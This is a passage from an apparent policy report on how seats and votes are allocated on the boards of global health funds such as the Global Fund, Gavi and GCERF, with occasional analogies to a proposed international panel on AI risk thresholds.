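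The interviewees broadly agreed that Africa should have a stronger voice in governing the Fund. Morrow Sodali did not recommend a third seat, but advised the board to consider its overall composition after agreeing on its strategic priorities. It noted that a separate review of composition was already under way.

### Short terms and unequal information

*Understanding the political economy of reforming global health initiatives* (Witter, Palmer and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found similar weaknesses across several funds. It concentrates on the Global Fund, Gavi and the Global Financing Facility, and draws on consultations with 335 informants and meeting participants in 66 countries between February and July 2023.

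Board members tend to serve for short periods, so a fund's permanent staff know far more about how it works than the people who are supposed to oversee them. The disadvantage is probably worse for large constituencies. One of Morrow Sodali's interviewees said that these constituencies kept to two-year terms at the Global Fund, while many donors stayed much longer. Morrow Sodali recommended three-year terms, which would not take a seat from any other constituency and might help the African members as much as a third vote would.

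Witter and colleagues also heard that recipient countries often sent ministers while donors sent officials from their aid agencies. A minister has more authority, but an official usually has more time to read the papers and get to know the staff. Some interviewees at the Global Fund wanted more ministers on its board, and others told Morrow Sodali that the workload made this unrealistic. In November 2026 Africa's two members were a minister and a deputy minister, so they were already senior but may have needed more time for board work.

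Several informants said that people could not speak openly in board meetings and that much of the influence lay in the "corridors" of Geneva and Washington. Donors and the funds' staff are in those cities all year, while representatives of poorer countries mostly are not. The informants doubted that formal membership gave recipient governments much real power.

These findings are limited because the researchers chose informants for their expertise and then followed up their suggestions, only 17 per cent of participants came from governments, and some people may have been counted twice. The complaints about boards also cover several funds together, so they may describe the Global Fund less well than another fund. Still, the complaints agree with what Morrow Sodali found at the Global Fund itself. A third African member would face the same short term, large volume of documents and distance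 from Geneva as the other two.

### Who could grant the seat

By 2026 the argument about timing no longer applied. The Global Fund closed its eighth replenishment in February, and the next pledging conference is probably about two years away. At the board's July meeting, some implementing constituencies asked for a broader review of its composition so that it would better reflect the countries most affected by the three diseases. The Developing Country NGO Delegation reported the request but did not name the constituencies.

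The African constituencies may not have been pressing hard for another seat by then. Their account of the July meeting discusses country leadership, procurement and African manufacturing, but not a seat. In November, Africa CDC told the incoming Executive Director that it expected progress above all on African ownership, sustainable financing and health sovereignty. The Fund had less money to distribute and planned to leave many countries, so a vote on its board may have become less valuable.

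In the Global Fund's *Coordinating Group Board Leadership Report*, written for the July meeting, the board's leaders also said that governance had to become "sharper, clearer and lighter". Adding seats would make it more cumbersome. In November 2026 the board still had 20 votes, including two for sub-Saharan Africa.

To gain another seat, the African governments would have to get the Bylaws amended, which presumably takes the usual double majority. Besides their own two votes, they would need five from other implementers and seven from the donor group. None of those 12 members would gain anything obvious from the change unless the donors got a seat as well. If the motion fails or nobody proposes one, the present seats remain. Opponents therefore never had to defend the existing distribution or vote against a fairer one. They could ask for more evidence in 2014 and a better explanation ten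 years later, without saying what would be enough.

Wealthier outsiders have also had trouble gaining a say on the board. In 2018 the donor group endorsed a way for new donors to join its voting constituencies by mutual consent, and in 2024 Morrow Sodali was still urging the group to put this into practice. So the obstacle is partly that those with seats are slow to share them, whoever is asking, although new donors can at least withhold money while they wait.

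African governments have so far been unable to change their own share of the votes, so they fail the third test of influence. Nalugala and colleagues conclude that they will have to win the seat through diplomacy, using Africa's natural resources and markets as leverage. The board's rules did not give them that leverage. On an AI panel, the European Union could bargain for seats in much the same way, because developers want to sell there. A small non-developing state with nothing that developers need would probably have to accept its initial share.

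## The seat the United States lost at Gavi

The United States lost its seat on Gavi's board at the start of 2026 because it had pledged no money for the new five-year period. By the end of July, Gavi had promised to work towards replacing several vaccines that the American health secretary distrusted. The United States won that promise by holding back $600 million, even though it no longer had a vote on the board.

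### How the seat went

In 2025 Mark Kevin Lloyd, a Trump administration official, held one of the five seats for donor governments on Gavi's board. By January 2026 Gavi's website no longer listed him, as Ravelo (2026) reported in *US loses Gavi board seat after withholding funding*. A Gavi spokesperson said that the donors divide the seats among themselves according to what each has committed for the period. The United States had not yet pledged anything.

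The money had been in doubt for months. In June 2024 the Biden administration had pledged at least $1.58 billion over five years (*First Lady Dr. Jill Biden announces $1.58 billion to support Gavi*, 2024). A year later, on the day of Gavi's fundraising summit, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the United States would stop funding Gavi. He accused it of ignoring vaccine safety but cited no evidence. Gavi still secured $9 billion (Reuters, *Global vaccine group Gavi secures $9 billion after funding summit*, 2025). Its target was $11.9 billion, and the United States had supplied 13 per cent of Gavi's funding since 2000 (KFF, *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review*, 2026).

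No vote was needed to remove the United States from the board. Minutes from Gavi (2025) show that in December the board reappointed the British, German and Japanese members and appointed one from the European Commission, all from 1 January. The Commission is the most likely replacement for the United States. However, the minutes do not record whose place it took, and it alternates with France every year, so the new member could have replaced France's instead.

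The table shows how the donors shared the five seats in July 2026, according to Gavi's *Declarations of Interest* (2026).

| Donor holding the seat | Donors sharing it |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Canada |
| Germany | Australia, Republic of Korea, Ireland, Luxembourg |
| European Commission | France, Spain, Greece, Portugal |
| Japan | Italy, Malta |
| Norway | Denmark, Netherlands, Sweden |

### Seats for money and seats by region

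Gavi fixes the number of donor seats but lets the donors decide who gets them. Under the 2020 procedures, donors group themselves around five anchor donors on whatever basis they agree on. Gavi itself assigns implementing governments to five "pre-determined" clusters according to set criteria. In July 2026 the clusters followed the World Health Organization's regions, with Africa divided by language.

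Each donor seat is also shared by far fewer members. Nineteen donors share five seats, about four to a seat. KFF counts 56 countries that qualify for Gavi's help in 2026, which would put about 11 in each cluster.

The chair of Gavi's board can invite anchor donors without a seat to closed sessions, which are otherwise only for members and their alternates. It is unclear whether the chair ever invited the United States.

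Gavi's rule can be read as a way to discipline powerful states. A government that stops paying loses its vote, and Gavi did not exempt the United States, although it was one of the first six donors. A donor's seat also lapses by default unless the donor makes a new pledge. African governments face the opposite default at the Global Fund, where existing seats stay as they are unless the board agrees to change them.

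The other reading is that Gavi gives votes in return for money, and that a large donor can get what it wants without a vote by threatening to leave or setting conditions for its return.

### A slower rule at the Global Fund

A large donor that stops paying the Global Fund can keep its vote for years. The fund's donor group also allots its own public seats, but it uses a formula from the Global Fund's *Donor Group revised process for public donor seat allocation* (2018).

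Every three years the group calculates each constituency's share of public donations. The current replenishment has a weight of 50 per cent, the previous three years 30 per cent, and the three years before that 20 per cent. Money paid in the current replenishment counts in full, while unpaid pledges count at 80 per cent.

A constituency with at least 12.5 per cent, or one eighth, of the total is guaranteed one of the eight seats. The group then divides the remaining share by the number of empty seats to get a lower threshold, and repeats this until it has filled every seat. A constituency with less than 6 per cent normally gets no seat.

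Suppose a donor has long given $33 of every $100 and then stops, while the other donors keep giving a total of $67. The table shows the first donor's share under the formula.

| Seat allocation | Donor's weighted contribution | Others' contribution | Donor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last one before it stops | $33.00 | $67 | 33% |
| First one after | $16.50 | $67 | 19.8% |
| Second one after | $6.60 | $67 | 9.0% |
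| Third one after | $0 | $67 | 0% |

The donor would be certain of a seat for three more years, and might keep it for another three because 9 per cent is above the minimum. This gives a country time to reconsider or to change governments, but it also lets a donor vote on how to spend money to which it no longer contributes.

New donors find it harder to get a seat. In 2017 seven donors had no place on the Global Fund's board as donors, according to Garmaise, in *Non-voting seat for new public donors created on Global Fund Board*. Together they had given more than $500 million by 2016, including $317 million from Russia. The board responded by creating a non-voting seat for public donors that pledge at least $10 million. To make room, it gave up a seat reserved for a Swiss citizen.

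From there, a donor can join any voting constituency that considers it like-minded enough. If none accepts it, it can gain the right to join by giving enough money. A proposal in November 2017 would have required $50 million in one replenishment and a pledge of another $50 million in the next. By March 2018 the donor group had doubled the total to $200 million. The Fund's own donor relations department had argued for low barriers, since new donors tend to start small. Six of the seven outsiders had announced pledges for 2017–2019, and the largest was $20 million.

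The donor group pointed out that $200 million was less than 2 per cent of a replenishment. Even so, the donors who already had votes decided how much everyone else had to contribute to get one. Of the seven, the Republic of Korea has since joined Japan's voting seat, and Qatar holds the non-voting seat.

### What the United States got without a vote

The dispute over vaccines began while the United States was still on Gavi's board. At the December 2025 meeting, a member not named in the minutes objected to vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. The member said that unless Gavi changed the vaccines it buys, the United States would suspend its funding and cut off a credit line of up to $1 billion, which let Gavi spend pledged money before donors had paid it. The chair of Gavi's programme committee replied that the evidence supported thimerosal's safety.

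The American health department said publicly in January that it would give Gavi no new money until Gavi had a plan to remove vaccines containing thimerosal and had started on it, according to Reuters' *US conditions funding to global vaccine group Gavi*. Anti-vaccine groups have long linked thimerosal to autism, although many studies have found no safety problem. Gavi answered that only its board could change the vaccine portfolio, and that scientific consensus would guide the decision.

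Implementing countries had the most to lose. Thimerosal stops germs from growing in multi-dose vials, and about 14 per cent of Gavi's portfolio consists of vaccines preserved this way, according to NPR's *U.S. ultimatum to vaccine group* (2026). Single-dose vials cost more and need more refrigerator space than many poor countries have.

KSL's *Trump administration unfreezes $600 million for Gavi for global vaccine effort* reports that Gavi's chief executive, Sania Nishtar, said in May that Gavi was moving away from vaccines with the mercury-based preservative. On 29 July the US health department, HHS, announced that the United States would release $600 million to Gavi. In return, Gavi would "make every effort" to switch to mercury-free versions of four kinds of vaccine: meningitis A, pneumococcal, hepatitis B and the five-in-one childhood vaccine.

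HHS said that, at American request, Gavi had also cut its Geneva staff, stopped buying COVID-19 vaccines for routine programmes, and reduced its funding for the World Health Organization, which has a vote on Gavi's board. HHS added that the United States expected to return to its seat on the board.

The United States therefore got more in July, when it had money to offer but no seat, than it had in December with a seat. In February, it had voted against the new catalytic priorities as a member of the Global Fund's board and lost 19 to one. These are only two cases, but in both the vote alone gave it very little influence.

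The deal was less one-sided than the HHS announcement makes it look. KFF describes Gavi's promise as a commitment to speed up a transition, so Gavi might have made some of these changes anyway. The replacement for the five-in-one vaccine also protects against polio, and two of the other replacements cover more strains. Gavi's budget was shrinking, and it had already planned a smaller staff from January 2026. The four commitments leave out the separate vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which NPR lists among those containing thimerosal.

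The administration was under pressure too. Congress had already approved the $600 million, which would have expired on 30 September, according to the Washington Examiner's *Vaccine alliance Gavi sees $600 million in funding restored*. Senator Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, helped HHS and Gavi negotiate, according to her office's *After Months of Pressure from Senator Shaheen*. Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, had also pressed for the money, as the committee's *Sen. Collins Announces State Department to Restore Full Contribution to GAVI* shows. A donor whose legislature did not want to pay could probably have demanded more.

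Gavi's timetables for replacing the vaccines would help show how much difference the United States made. If Gavi set earlier dates after January 2026, the American money probably sped up the replacement. Otherwise, the United States may have paid Gavi for what it already planned to do.

HHS acknowledged that Gavi's board still has to approve the changes and that manufacturers and countries have to act as well. Implementing governments will have their five votes, too few to block a motion at a full meeting. HHS has also said that future American support will depend on progress, so every member will know that rejecting the changes could lose Gavi that support.

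Gavi now records the $600 million as provided for 2026–2030, which is 38 per cent of the Biden pledge. Nothing published by early December 2026 appears to confirm that the United States is back on the board. All five donor seats were full in July, so some other donors would have to regroup to make room for the United States.

On balance, these events better fit the view that influence depends on money. The rule took away the American vote, but that was one vote in 27, and the United States could bargain without it. An AI panel might suspend any state that refused to apply its thresholds to the developers it hosts. If the United States were suspended, it would still host most developers, and the other members might offer weaker thresholds to persuade it to return. Suspension would be a stronger penalty if developers also lost something they wanted, such as access to the other members' markets.

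### Who paid for the withdrawal

While the United States was giving nothing, Gavi cut its support for countries. With about $10 billion available for 2026–2030, the board took $200 million from global vaccine stockpiles and halved a $200 million contingency budget, according to AllAfrica's *Gavi to Boost Funding for Fragile States Despite Tight Budget*. Gavi had been paying for up to 85 per cent of the expected need for malaria vaccines in areas with moderate or high transmission. In January 2026 it lowered this limit to 70 per cent for areas ordering the vaccine for the first time.

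Other rich countries had also cut their aid, so the United States was not the only cause of the shortfall. But the Biden pledge of $1.58 billion would have covered most of the $1.9 billion that Gavi still lacked in July 2026, according to The Pharma Letter's *USA to free up $600 million in withheld funding* (2026). At its July meeting, the board kept its target of reaching 500 million children (Gavi, 2026). AllAfrica's *Gavi Doubles Down On Global Immunization Drive, Targets 500 Million More Children* reported that the board also extended a European Investment Bank facility, which lets Gavi draw up to €500 million early against donors' commitments but cannot replace a missing pledge.

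The main weakness of treating the lost seat as discipline is that the United States gave up a vote, while implementing countries, which had no part in the dispute, faced cuts to their vaccine supply.

Two organisations without a seat on Gavi's board then reversed one of the cuts. On 27 November Gavi said it would use $214 million from GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker, to restore malaria support to 85 per cent (Tin Tức, *Gavi khôi phục nguồn tài trợ vaccine phòng bệnh sốt rét*, 2026). Countries with malaria benefited, but because the money was for malaria, the board could not have used it to refill the stockpiles even if it had preferred to.

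Donors can also earmark money by saying where it must not go. The United States will not let any of its contribution to Gavi reach the World Health Organization (WHO). Gavi could in principle pay the WHO from other donors' money, so the ban alone might change little. The general cut in Gavi's funding for the WHO that HHS described would matter more, because it would affect money from every donor.

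### The Gates Foundation's seat

Like UNICEF and the World Bank, the Gates Foundation has its own permanent seat on Gavi's board. It promised $750 million to help start Gavi. If it stopped paying, it would keep its vote unless it gave up the seat, failed to name a member for more than a year, or lost the seat through a change to the Statutes.

The Gates Foundation's money probably gives it far more influence than its vote does. It pledged $1.6 billion in June 2025, almost exactly what the Biden administration had pledged a year earlier. The foundation had given $7.7 billion over 25 years, more than any other private donor, according to CIDRAP's *Gates Foundation pledges $1.6 billion to bolster Gavi's childhood vaccine efforts*. It also co-hosted the 2025 summit with the European Union and Gavi, so it helped raise the money that the board would later spend.

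The Foundation also has a stronger position on some committees than on the full board. Its board member, Greg Widmyer, sits on the Governance Committee, which recommends the chair and the unaffiliated members, and on the Market-Sensitive Decisions Committee, which can decide some matters for the board. Implementing governments have five votes on the board to the Foundation's one, but they received only two of the 14 places on the Market-Sensitive Decisions Committee in the December 2025 appointments.

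It is harder to say what the Foundation has done with this influence, because it has kept paying, whereas Gavi's position can be compared before and after American money stopped. If the Foundation threatened to leave, Gavi would risk losing about as much as it lost when the United States abandoned the Biden pledge. Making the Foundation's vote depend on its pledges would hardly weaken that threat, since the Foundation could do without one vote in 27 much more easily than Gavi could do without $1.6 billion.

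## Seats for NGOs and affected communities

NGOs and people affected by AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria hold three of the Global Fund's 20 votes, and civil society holds one of Gavi's 27. Unlike the Gates Foundation, they have no large contribution to withhold, so they depend much more on their votes and allies. At the Global Fund, their obvious allies are the seven developing-country governments in the implementer group, although many NGOs also want the Fund to keep a check on those governments.

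### How the communities delegation gained its vote

The communities delegation speaks for people living with the three diseases. At first it took part in all board discussions but could not vote. In October 2003 the board asked a committee how the delegation could gain a vote "without affecting the existing voting mechanism", according to the Global Fund's *Sixth Board Meeting* (2003). Rivers reported that by March 2004 a growing number of board members were unhappy that the delegation still had no vote. The board gave it one on 30 June.

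The Global Fund's decision, *Voting Rights for Communities* (2004), limits the seat to an NGO representative who either lives with HIV or comes from a community living with tuberculosis or malaria. The board gave the seat a vote before adding a matching one for donors, so at first the implementer group had ten votes and the donor group nine. The board said it would add the donor vote when enough new donor money became available.

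Donors lost little, because the board counts the two groups separately and four donor-group members could still block any motion. The new vote mattered more among the implementers. Before June 2004 a motion needed six of their nine votes, so six governments could supply those votes without any NGO. Afterwards a motion needed seven of their ten votes, so even if six governments supported it, the seventh could block it together with the communities member and both NGO members.

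### How the delegations choose their members

People apply to join the communities delegation. In its call for members, the Communities Delegation (2024) asked for people who were living with HIV, had current or past tuberculosis, or were living with or affected by malaria. Applicants also had to speak and write English clearly and have experience of governing an institution, links to community networks, a letter of support from an outside organisation and at least four free hours a week. The delegation especially encouraged sex workers, people who use drugs, men who have sex with men and transgender people to apply.

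The NGO delegations recruit through open calls too. The Developing Country NGO Delegation (2024) looked for people under 30 from regions where it had gaps. Its members elected their next board member and alternate at a retreat in July 2026, according to the delegation's *News and Opinions* page. The developed-country NGOs invited nominations for their seat in 2013 and let the incoming member attend a board meeting before taking over (Garmaise, *Call for Nominations for Board Member, Developed Country NGO Delegation*, 2013). Their delegation in May 2025 included staff of Médecins Sans Frontières and Plan International, according to the Global Fund's list of participants.

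The delegations seem to pass on experience well. The board members for the communities and developed-country NGO delegations in November 2026 had both been alternates in May 2025. One current alternate, Katy Kydd Wright, has belonged to the developed-country NGO delegation since 2015.

The three delegations do not always take a joint position at board meetings, according to GFAN. In May 2025 they had people on all three of the board's standing committees, and someone from the French AIDS charity Sidaction sat in France's delegation.

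### A clash over national committees

The clearest clash between these delegations and implementing governments came in June 2004, over the national committees that prepare applications and oversee grants. Studies had found that many of these committees neglected the partnership with non-government groups that the Fund expected. In response, a board committee proposed eight binding rules. One would have required every national committee to include people living with or affected by the diseases, and another would have given non-government groups at least 40 per cent of the places.

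*Board Decisions Regarding CCMs* (Rivers 2004) describes a "barrage of complaints" about the rules, mostly from the governments of developing countries but also from some donors. They found the rules too prescriptive, and some said the rules would make it harder for governments to lead the national committees. Civil society members defended the rules vigorously, but only one government member spoke in favour. Some of the governments that objected had earlier accepted the rules by consensus in the committee that drafted them.

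The board turned all eight rules into recommendations on 30 June, the day the communities delegation gained its vote, according to the Global Fund's *Country Coordinating Mechanisms* (2004). The new vote was not enough to pass the rules, because the three delegations also needed the support of at least four developing-country governments. With one government's support they could have blocked the weaker version, but that would have left the board with no new guidance.

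The Fund's Partnership Forum, a wider gathering of people involved in its work, objected strongly in July. In November the committee proposed a shorter list, which the board approved. The table shows what became of the rules, according to *Country Coordinating Mechanisms (CCMs)* (Rivers, 2004).

| Rule proposed in June 2004 | Status after November 2004 |
|---|---|
| People living with or affected by the diseases must be members | Binding |
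| Each non-government sector selects its own members | Binding |
| Open procedures for reviewing submissions and taking advice (three rules, later merged) | Binding |
| Non-government groups hold at least 40 per cent of places | Recommendation |
| The committee sends the Fund a list of its members each year for publication | Recommendation |
| The chair and vice-chair come from different sectors | Recommendation |

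The binding rules applied from Round 5. If a national committee did not follow them, the Fund's staff would apparently reject its application before the expert reviewers or the board considered it.

This is the best-documented policy change that the three delegations helped to win. If everyone attended, at least four developing-country governments must have accepted rules that the board, led by developing-country governments, had rejected five months earlier. The governments gave up less than they would have under the original proposal, since they could still limit the number of non-government members and keep both leadership posts. But each sector's right to choose its own members was probably worth more to NGOs than a fixed share of places, which a ministry could have filled with friendly organisations. It is hard to say how much the delegations' votes contributed, because the Partnership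 Forum was pressing for the same change from outside.

Practice also changed less than the rules did. Bruen and colleagues cite a study of Peru's committee between 2004 and 2007, which found no effective safeguards for the participation of different sectors. An independent panel that reviewed the Fund after fraud allegations in 2011 concluded that national committees too often "only pay lip service to inclusive decision-making". The Fund planned to start monitoring minimum standards in January 2015, a decade after the vote. The 40 per cent share was still only a recommendation when Lambin and colleagues described it in 2025.

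### A common front on Round 5

On 19 November 2004, the board approved the binding rules, and NGOs and developing-country governments together won the launch of Round 5, which the United States wanted to delay. The Advocate's *Bush administration urges Global Fund delay new grants* (2004) reported that Rossert, the developed-country NGO member and the board's vice-chair, publicly backed a new round before the vote. A large majority of delegates at the Partnership Forum had also called for a launch that November or in early 2005, according to Aidspan.

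Their unity mattered because the launch needed seven implementer votes as well as six from the donor group. The board's June decision confirms that the two-thirds rule already applied, so the United States was one donor short of a veto. If four implementers had not voted for the launch, the United States would have got the delay it wanted without another donor's support.

The alliance may have won the July approval date that the implementers had asked for, rather than the September 2005 date that Aidspan reported. The decision published as the Global Fund's *Round 5* (2004) gives July, though that date may come from an earlier draft.

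NGOs and implementing governments thus agreed that more money should reach implementing countries but disagreed over who should control it there. The 2021 strategy vote fits this pattern, since it involved a dispute over the roles of governments and communities. The NGO and community seats therefore help implementing governments get money from reluctant donors, but can weaken those governments when the board sets conditions for its use. However, some donor governments had also opposed the binding rules, so the NGOs were not simply voting with donors in 2004.

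For someone whom the health ministry ignores, a weaker government may be exactly what the seats are for.

### Gavi's single seat

Gavi gives civil society much less power than the Global Fund does. According to Lambin and colleagues, Gavi's one civil society seat serves more than 4,000 organisations from rich and poor countries, while the Global Fund has separate seats for NGOs from rich countries and NGOs from poor ones. The Gavi member supplies only one of the ten votes needed to block a motion at a full meeting, whereas each of the Global Fund's three civil society delegations supplies one of the four needed there.

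Gavi has no seat for affected communities. Such a seat might be difficult to fill, because people with HIV can organise around a shared diagnosis, whereas most of the people Gavi serves are healthy infants. A communities delegation for a panel on AI risk thresholds would be even harder to find, because frontier AI could affect almost anyone and no diagnosis would show who belonged in the delegation.

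Gavi has tried to give organisations from poorer countries more weight within the single seat. A northern organisation used to host the civil society constituency, but the host is now Amref, a health organisation based in Nairobi. A Gavi official told Lambin and colleagues that the whole alliance had supported the move because it was "high time that we changed some of the dynamics". Gavi also pays for staff to help the constituency's members coordinate.

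This is Gavi's own account of its motives. Moving the host did not give civil society another vote, but it could still change which organisations shape the constituency's position. A good test would be whether African and Asian NGOs now draft more of the constituency's statements than they did when the host was in the north.

### Whom the delegates represent

Gómez and Atun set out the main argument for these seats. A government may not know what its people need, or may have no reason to find out, so people with the diseases should be able to tell the board themselves. The argument is strongest where the law treats those people as criminals, because a health minister whose government arrests people who use drugs is unlikely to argue for clean needles at a board meeting in Geneva.

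National committees cannot always fill this gap. A Global Fund official told Lambin and colleagues that it was still hard to involve people with HIV at that level, partly because some countries marginalise or criminalise them. A seat on the global board lets at least a few of them speak without their government's permission. The official also thought programmes worked badly without communities' involvement, and that the Fund had not yet convinced everyone of this.

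The main objection is that the delegates' mandate is unclear. Members join the communities delegation as individuals, and most people with malaria have no part in choosing them. A minister on the board at least answers to a government that can dismiss him, although the other countries in his constituency usually cannot.

Confidentiality makes the problem worse. Members of the communities delegation must consult their communities while keeping all papers for upcoming board and committee meetings secret. A delegate can ask other people with tuberculosis what they need, but cannot show them the proposal the board is about to vote on. The Fund publishes the papers only after the meeting. Releasing the less sensitive drafts in advance could make consultation easier.

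NGOs also depend on grants. Bruen and colleagues point out that an NGO may have to answer to both its donors and the people it serves, who can want different things. The Developing Country NGO Delegation represents some organisations that run Global Fund programmes and others that do not. Its *How We Work* page lists "funding for civil society" first among its policy priorities for 2024–25. In July 2026 the delegation asked for continued support for local organisations in countries that the Fund plans to leave.

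That request would help the delegation's own constituents, but it could also protect patients whom no government clinic will treat. Implementing governments have a similar conflict, because they too vote on money that their own programmes may receive. The evidence that such conflicts cause harm is stronger within countries than on the board. Lambin and colleagues cite research from Peru which found that NGOs became less able to hold the government to its agreements once they ran programmes themselves.

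A third objection is that the seats favour people who already know how the Fund works. Lambin and colleagues found that smaller and less professional organisations, especially from poorer countries, were less able to take part fully. They also cite research showing that NGOs fluent in "Geneva bureaucracy and language" were more likely to win grants. That research covers funding within countries, but the entry rules for the communities delegation probably have a similar effect on who reaches the board, since they exclude, for example, someone with malaria who speaks only Portuguese and has never sat on a committee.

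Some delegates have long experience with the Fund. The board's new vice-chair, Hourcade Bellocq, has worked with it for more than two decades, in both the communities and the Latin American constituencies, and has served on the Technical Review Panel, according to the Global Fund. Someone with that background can follow a complicated negotiation much better than a newcomer. But if the delegations keep choosing people like him, the seats may represent experienced campaigners better than they represent most patients.

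### How much influence the delegations have

The Developing Country NGO Delegation's *The Global Fund Board* page says that all three NGO and community delegations "have power to influence decisions" and that the board takes their voice seriously. It names no decision that they changed. The delegation has a reason to claim influence, since its members need to persuade other NGOs that the work is worthwhile.

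However, after several donors suspended their funding in 2011, the Fund concentrated on regaining their confidence, and Bruen and colleagues report concerns that this risked alienating civil society from the reforms. Critics also complained that a later proposal on tiered pricing, under which countries pay different prices, had been developed in private without many NGOs or poorer governments. The delegations had voting seats throughout, but a vote gives them less influence if others have already settled the proposal.

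A Global Fund official told Lambin and colleagues that civil society organisations often ask for "more power" on the board, such as a veto. They are one vote short of a veto. A fourth seat, whether added or taken from a government, would let them block any motion on their own. The developing-country governments could then no longer settle the implementer group's position without NGO support, even when all seven agreed. Any four of these governments could probably block the change in seats.

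## Other funds that borrowed or changed the design

The Global Community Engagement and Resilience Fund (GCERF), a Swiss foundation in Geneva, mainly pays local groups to steer people away from extremist violence. In 2014 its founders planned a board with two voting groups, much like the Global Fund's, but by the end of that year it had a board that counted all votes together.

### From two groups to one pool

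Governments, international organisations, NGOs and companies planned GCERF at three meetings between November 2013 and February 2014. The framework they agreed on, which GCERF (2014) attached to a paper for its first board meeting, described a board of two equal groups. In its 15-seat example, the chair sits outside the groups and each group has seven members. One group combines donors with a company and a foundation, and the other combines five implementing countries with two NGO members.

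If consensus failed, a motion would need a majority in each group, or four of its seven votes. The five implementing countries could have blocked any motion with one vote to spare. The sentence that sets this rule contains a stray "five" before "the majority", so an earlier draft may have required five votes from each group. If so, three members of a group could have blocked a motion under that draft, and the founders weakened the veto before they finished the text.

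GCERF's staff then removed it. Their draft Bylaws put all voting members into one pool and let a simple majority decide. In a footnote to GCERF's *Governance Documents Part 1* (2014), they acknowledged a "significant departure" from the framework and said they were proposing it "initially, for the sake of simplicity". They were free to depart from the framework because it had no legal status. The same paper lists the Global Fund, Gavi and the Global Partnership for Education, a fund for schooling, as sources of best practice for the draft.

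The board approved the Bylaws, with changes to the draft, at its first meeting in November 2014. Members renamed two of the seats and limited the emergency powers of the chair and the Executive Director to grave threats to the fund's operations or reputation. They did not change the voting rule. It is unclear whether anyone objected to it, and members who expected to agree on everything may not have thought it mattered.

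GCERF has kept the simple majority that was meant to apply "initially". The board has amended the Bylaws four times since then, but the current version, GCERF's *Bylaws* (2023), still requires a majority of the voting members present. The board did not change them at its latest recorded meeting, according to GCERF's *24th Board Meeting Decisions* (2026).

The table shows what the change meant for the implementing countries, which GCERF calls partner countries, if every member attends.

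| Rules | Implementing countries' votes | Votes needed to block | Allies they need to block | Allies they need to pass a motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework, April 2014 | 5 of 14 | 4 from one group | 0 | 4, all from the donor group |
| Bylaws, November 2014 | 5 of 15 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Bylaws, June 2023 | 6 of 15 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

As at Gavi, the implementing countries lost their veto but found it easier to pass a motion. They now need two allies, neither of which has to be a donor. The three votes held by neither group belong to Switzerland as the host state, to the private sector and foundations, and to civil society and think tanks. The six donors are formally in the same position as the implementing countries, but they probably find allies more easily, among the first two.

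In 2014 civil society, think tanks, companies and foundations had one board seat each. They now share two seats, while donors and implementing countries have each gained one. The four members may have agreed to this, but they would have needed four allies to block it. The Bylaws set no special majority for amendments, so eight votes are presumably enough to redistribute the seats, provided the Swiss authority that supervises foundations consents.

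### How GCERF's board works in practice

Empty donor seats may recently have helped the implementing countries. The British and Qatari ambassadors had left the board by June 2026, and GCERF's website lists no board member from either country. It lists members for all six implementing seats but only four of the six donor seats. If 13 members attend, seven votes can pass or block a motion, so the implementing countries need only one ally. If only ten, the quorum, or 11 attend, they can pass a motion by themselves.

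However, the list may be out of date. It does not mention Uzbekistan, whose representative welcomed his country's inclusion on the board in June, according to GCERF's *Report of the 24th Board Meeting* (2026). A fund that loses donors also has less money for its board to distribute, regardless of how the board votes.

GCERF's seats also represent far fewer countries than the Global Fund's. On the list, 20 implementing countries share six seats. Nigeria shares one with Ghana alone, which gives it 3.3 per cent of the board's votes, about 15 times its share at the Global Fund. Countries that share a seat can apparently still speak for themselves. Kenya and Somalia both spoke in the opening discussion in June, as did Mali and Mauritania, though each pair shares a constituency. Many of the speakers described programmes in their own countries, much as health ministers were said to do at Gavi. This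 matters less when other countries in the same constituency can also speak.

The chair of GCERF's board can seek a decision between meetings only in exceptional circumstances, and a single objection blocks it. The chair has no vote but can declare consensus, subject to objection, or postpone a matter if nobody calls for a vote. An ordinary member needs another voting member to second a call for a vote. The present chair, Stefano Manservisi, was a senior official at the European Commission, which holds a donor seat. GCERF does not require the post to alternate between donors and implementing countries.

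The implementing countries may have needed a board veto less because they have some control at home. The founders wanted every project to have the national government's support, so a minister who loses a vote in Geneva may still be able to keep a project out of the country. A non-developing state that lost a vote on an AI risk threshold would not have this protection, because it could not keep the effects of a dangerous model outside its borders.

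### Two funds at the World Bank

The Investors Group governs the Global Financing Facility, the World Bank-hosted fund for women's and children's health. It includes donor and implementing governments, UN agencies, the World Bank, companies and civil society. Lambin and colleagues report that, under the Facility's model, an implementing country can vote only if it helps finance the Facility's priorities from its own budget. Other prospective recipients can only advise. Of the group's 32 seats, the two for civil society and the one for youth also have no vote.

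This condition is easier to defend if a country can meet it by spending on its own clinics than if it has to pay into the common fund, which would be closer to an entry fee. Burkina Faso and Côte d'Ivoire have joined the Investors Group and contribute to the Facility's trust fund, but Lambin and colleagues do not say that these contributions gave them a vote. Their evidence for the advisory role of other countries is an interview with someone from Gavi, so the Facility's own rules would be a better guide.

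A country without a vote cannot help block a motion, whatever majority the Investors Group requires. The Facility supports 36 low-income and lower-middle-income countries. Those least able to raise money domestically are the most likely to be advisers. The rule also puts pressure on governments to spend more. A Facility official told Lambin and colleagues that some had to be "pushed" into contributing more of their own money.

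The Gates Foundation chaired the Facility's Investors Group alone until 2019, when a donor country and an implementing country took over as co-chairs. An implementing country can therefore help run the meetings while other implementing countries have no vote.

If a panel on AI risk thresholds gave votes only to states that helped pay for model testing, it would divide non-developing states by wealth. Norway could easily pay, but Sierra Leone might have to choose between a vote and something its people needed more.

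The Pandemic Fund, which finances preparations for future outbreaks, shows how much a host can decide before a new board begins work. The World Bank's Executive Directors approved the fund's creation on 30 June 2022, with support from the G20. They also approved the Bank's role as secretariat, trustee and one of the organisations that carry out projects, according to the governance framework from the Pandemic Fund (2023). The poorest countries have few votes at the World Bank, so they had very little formal power over these decisions. According to the framework, 19 governments and three foundations or philanthropies had announced contributions.

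The Global Fund and Gavi are independent foundations whose boards choose the head of staff. At a fund whose secretariat belongs to its host, by contrast, board members who are unhappy with the staff probably have to raise the problem with the host, even if seats are divided equally. For weaker states, who employs the proposal writers may matter as much as the number of votes.

### Equal halves at the climate funds

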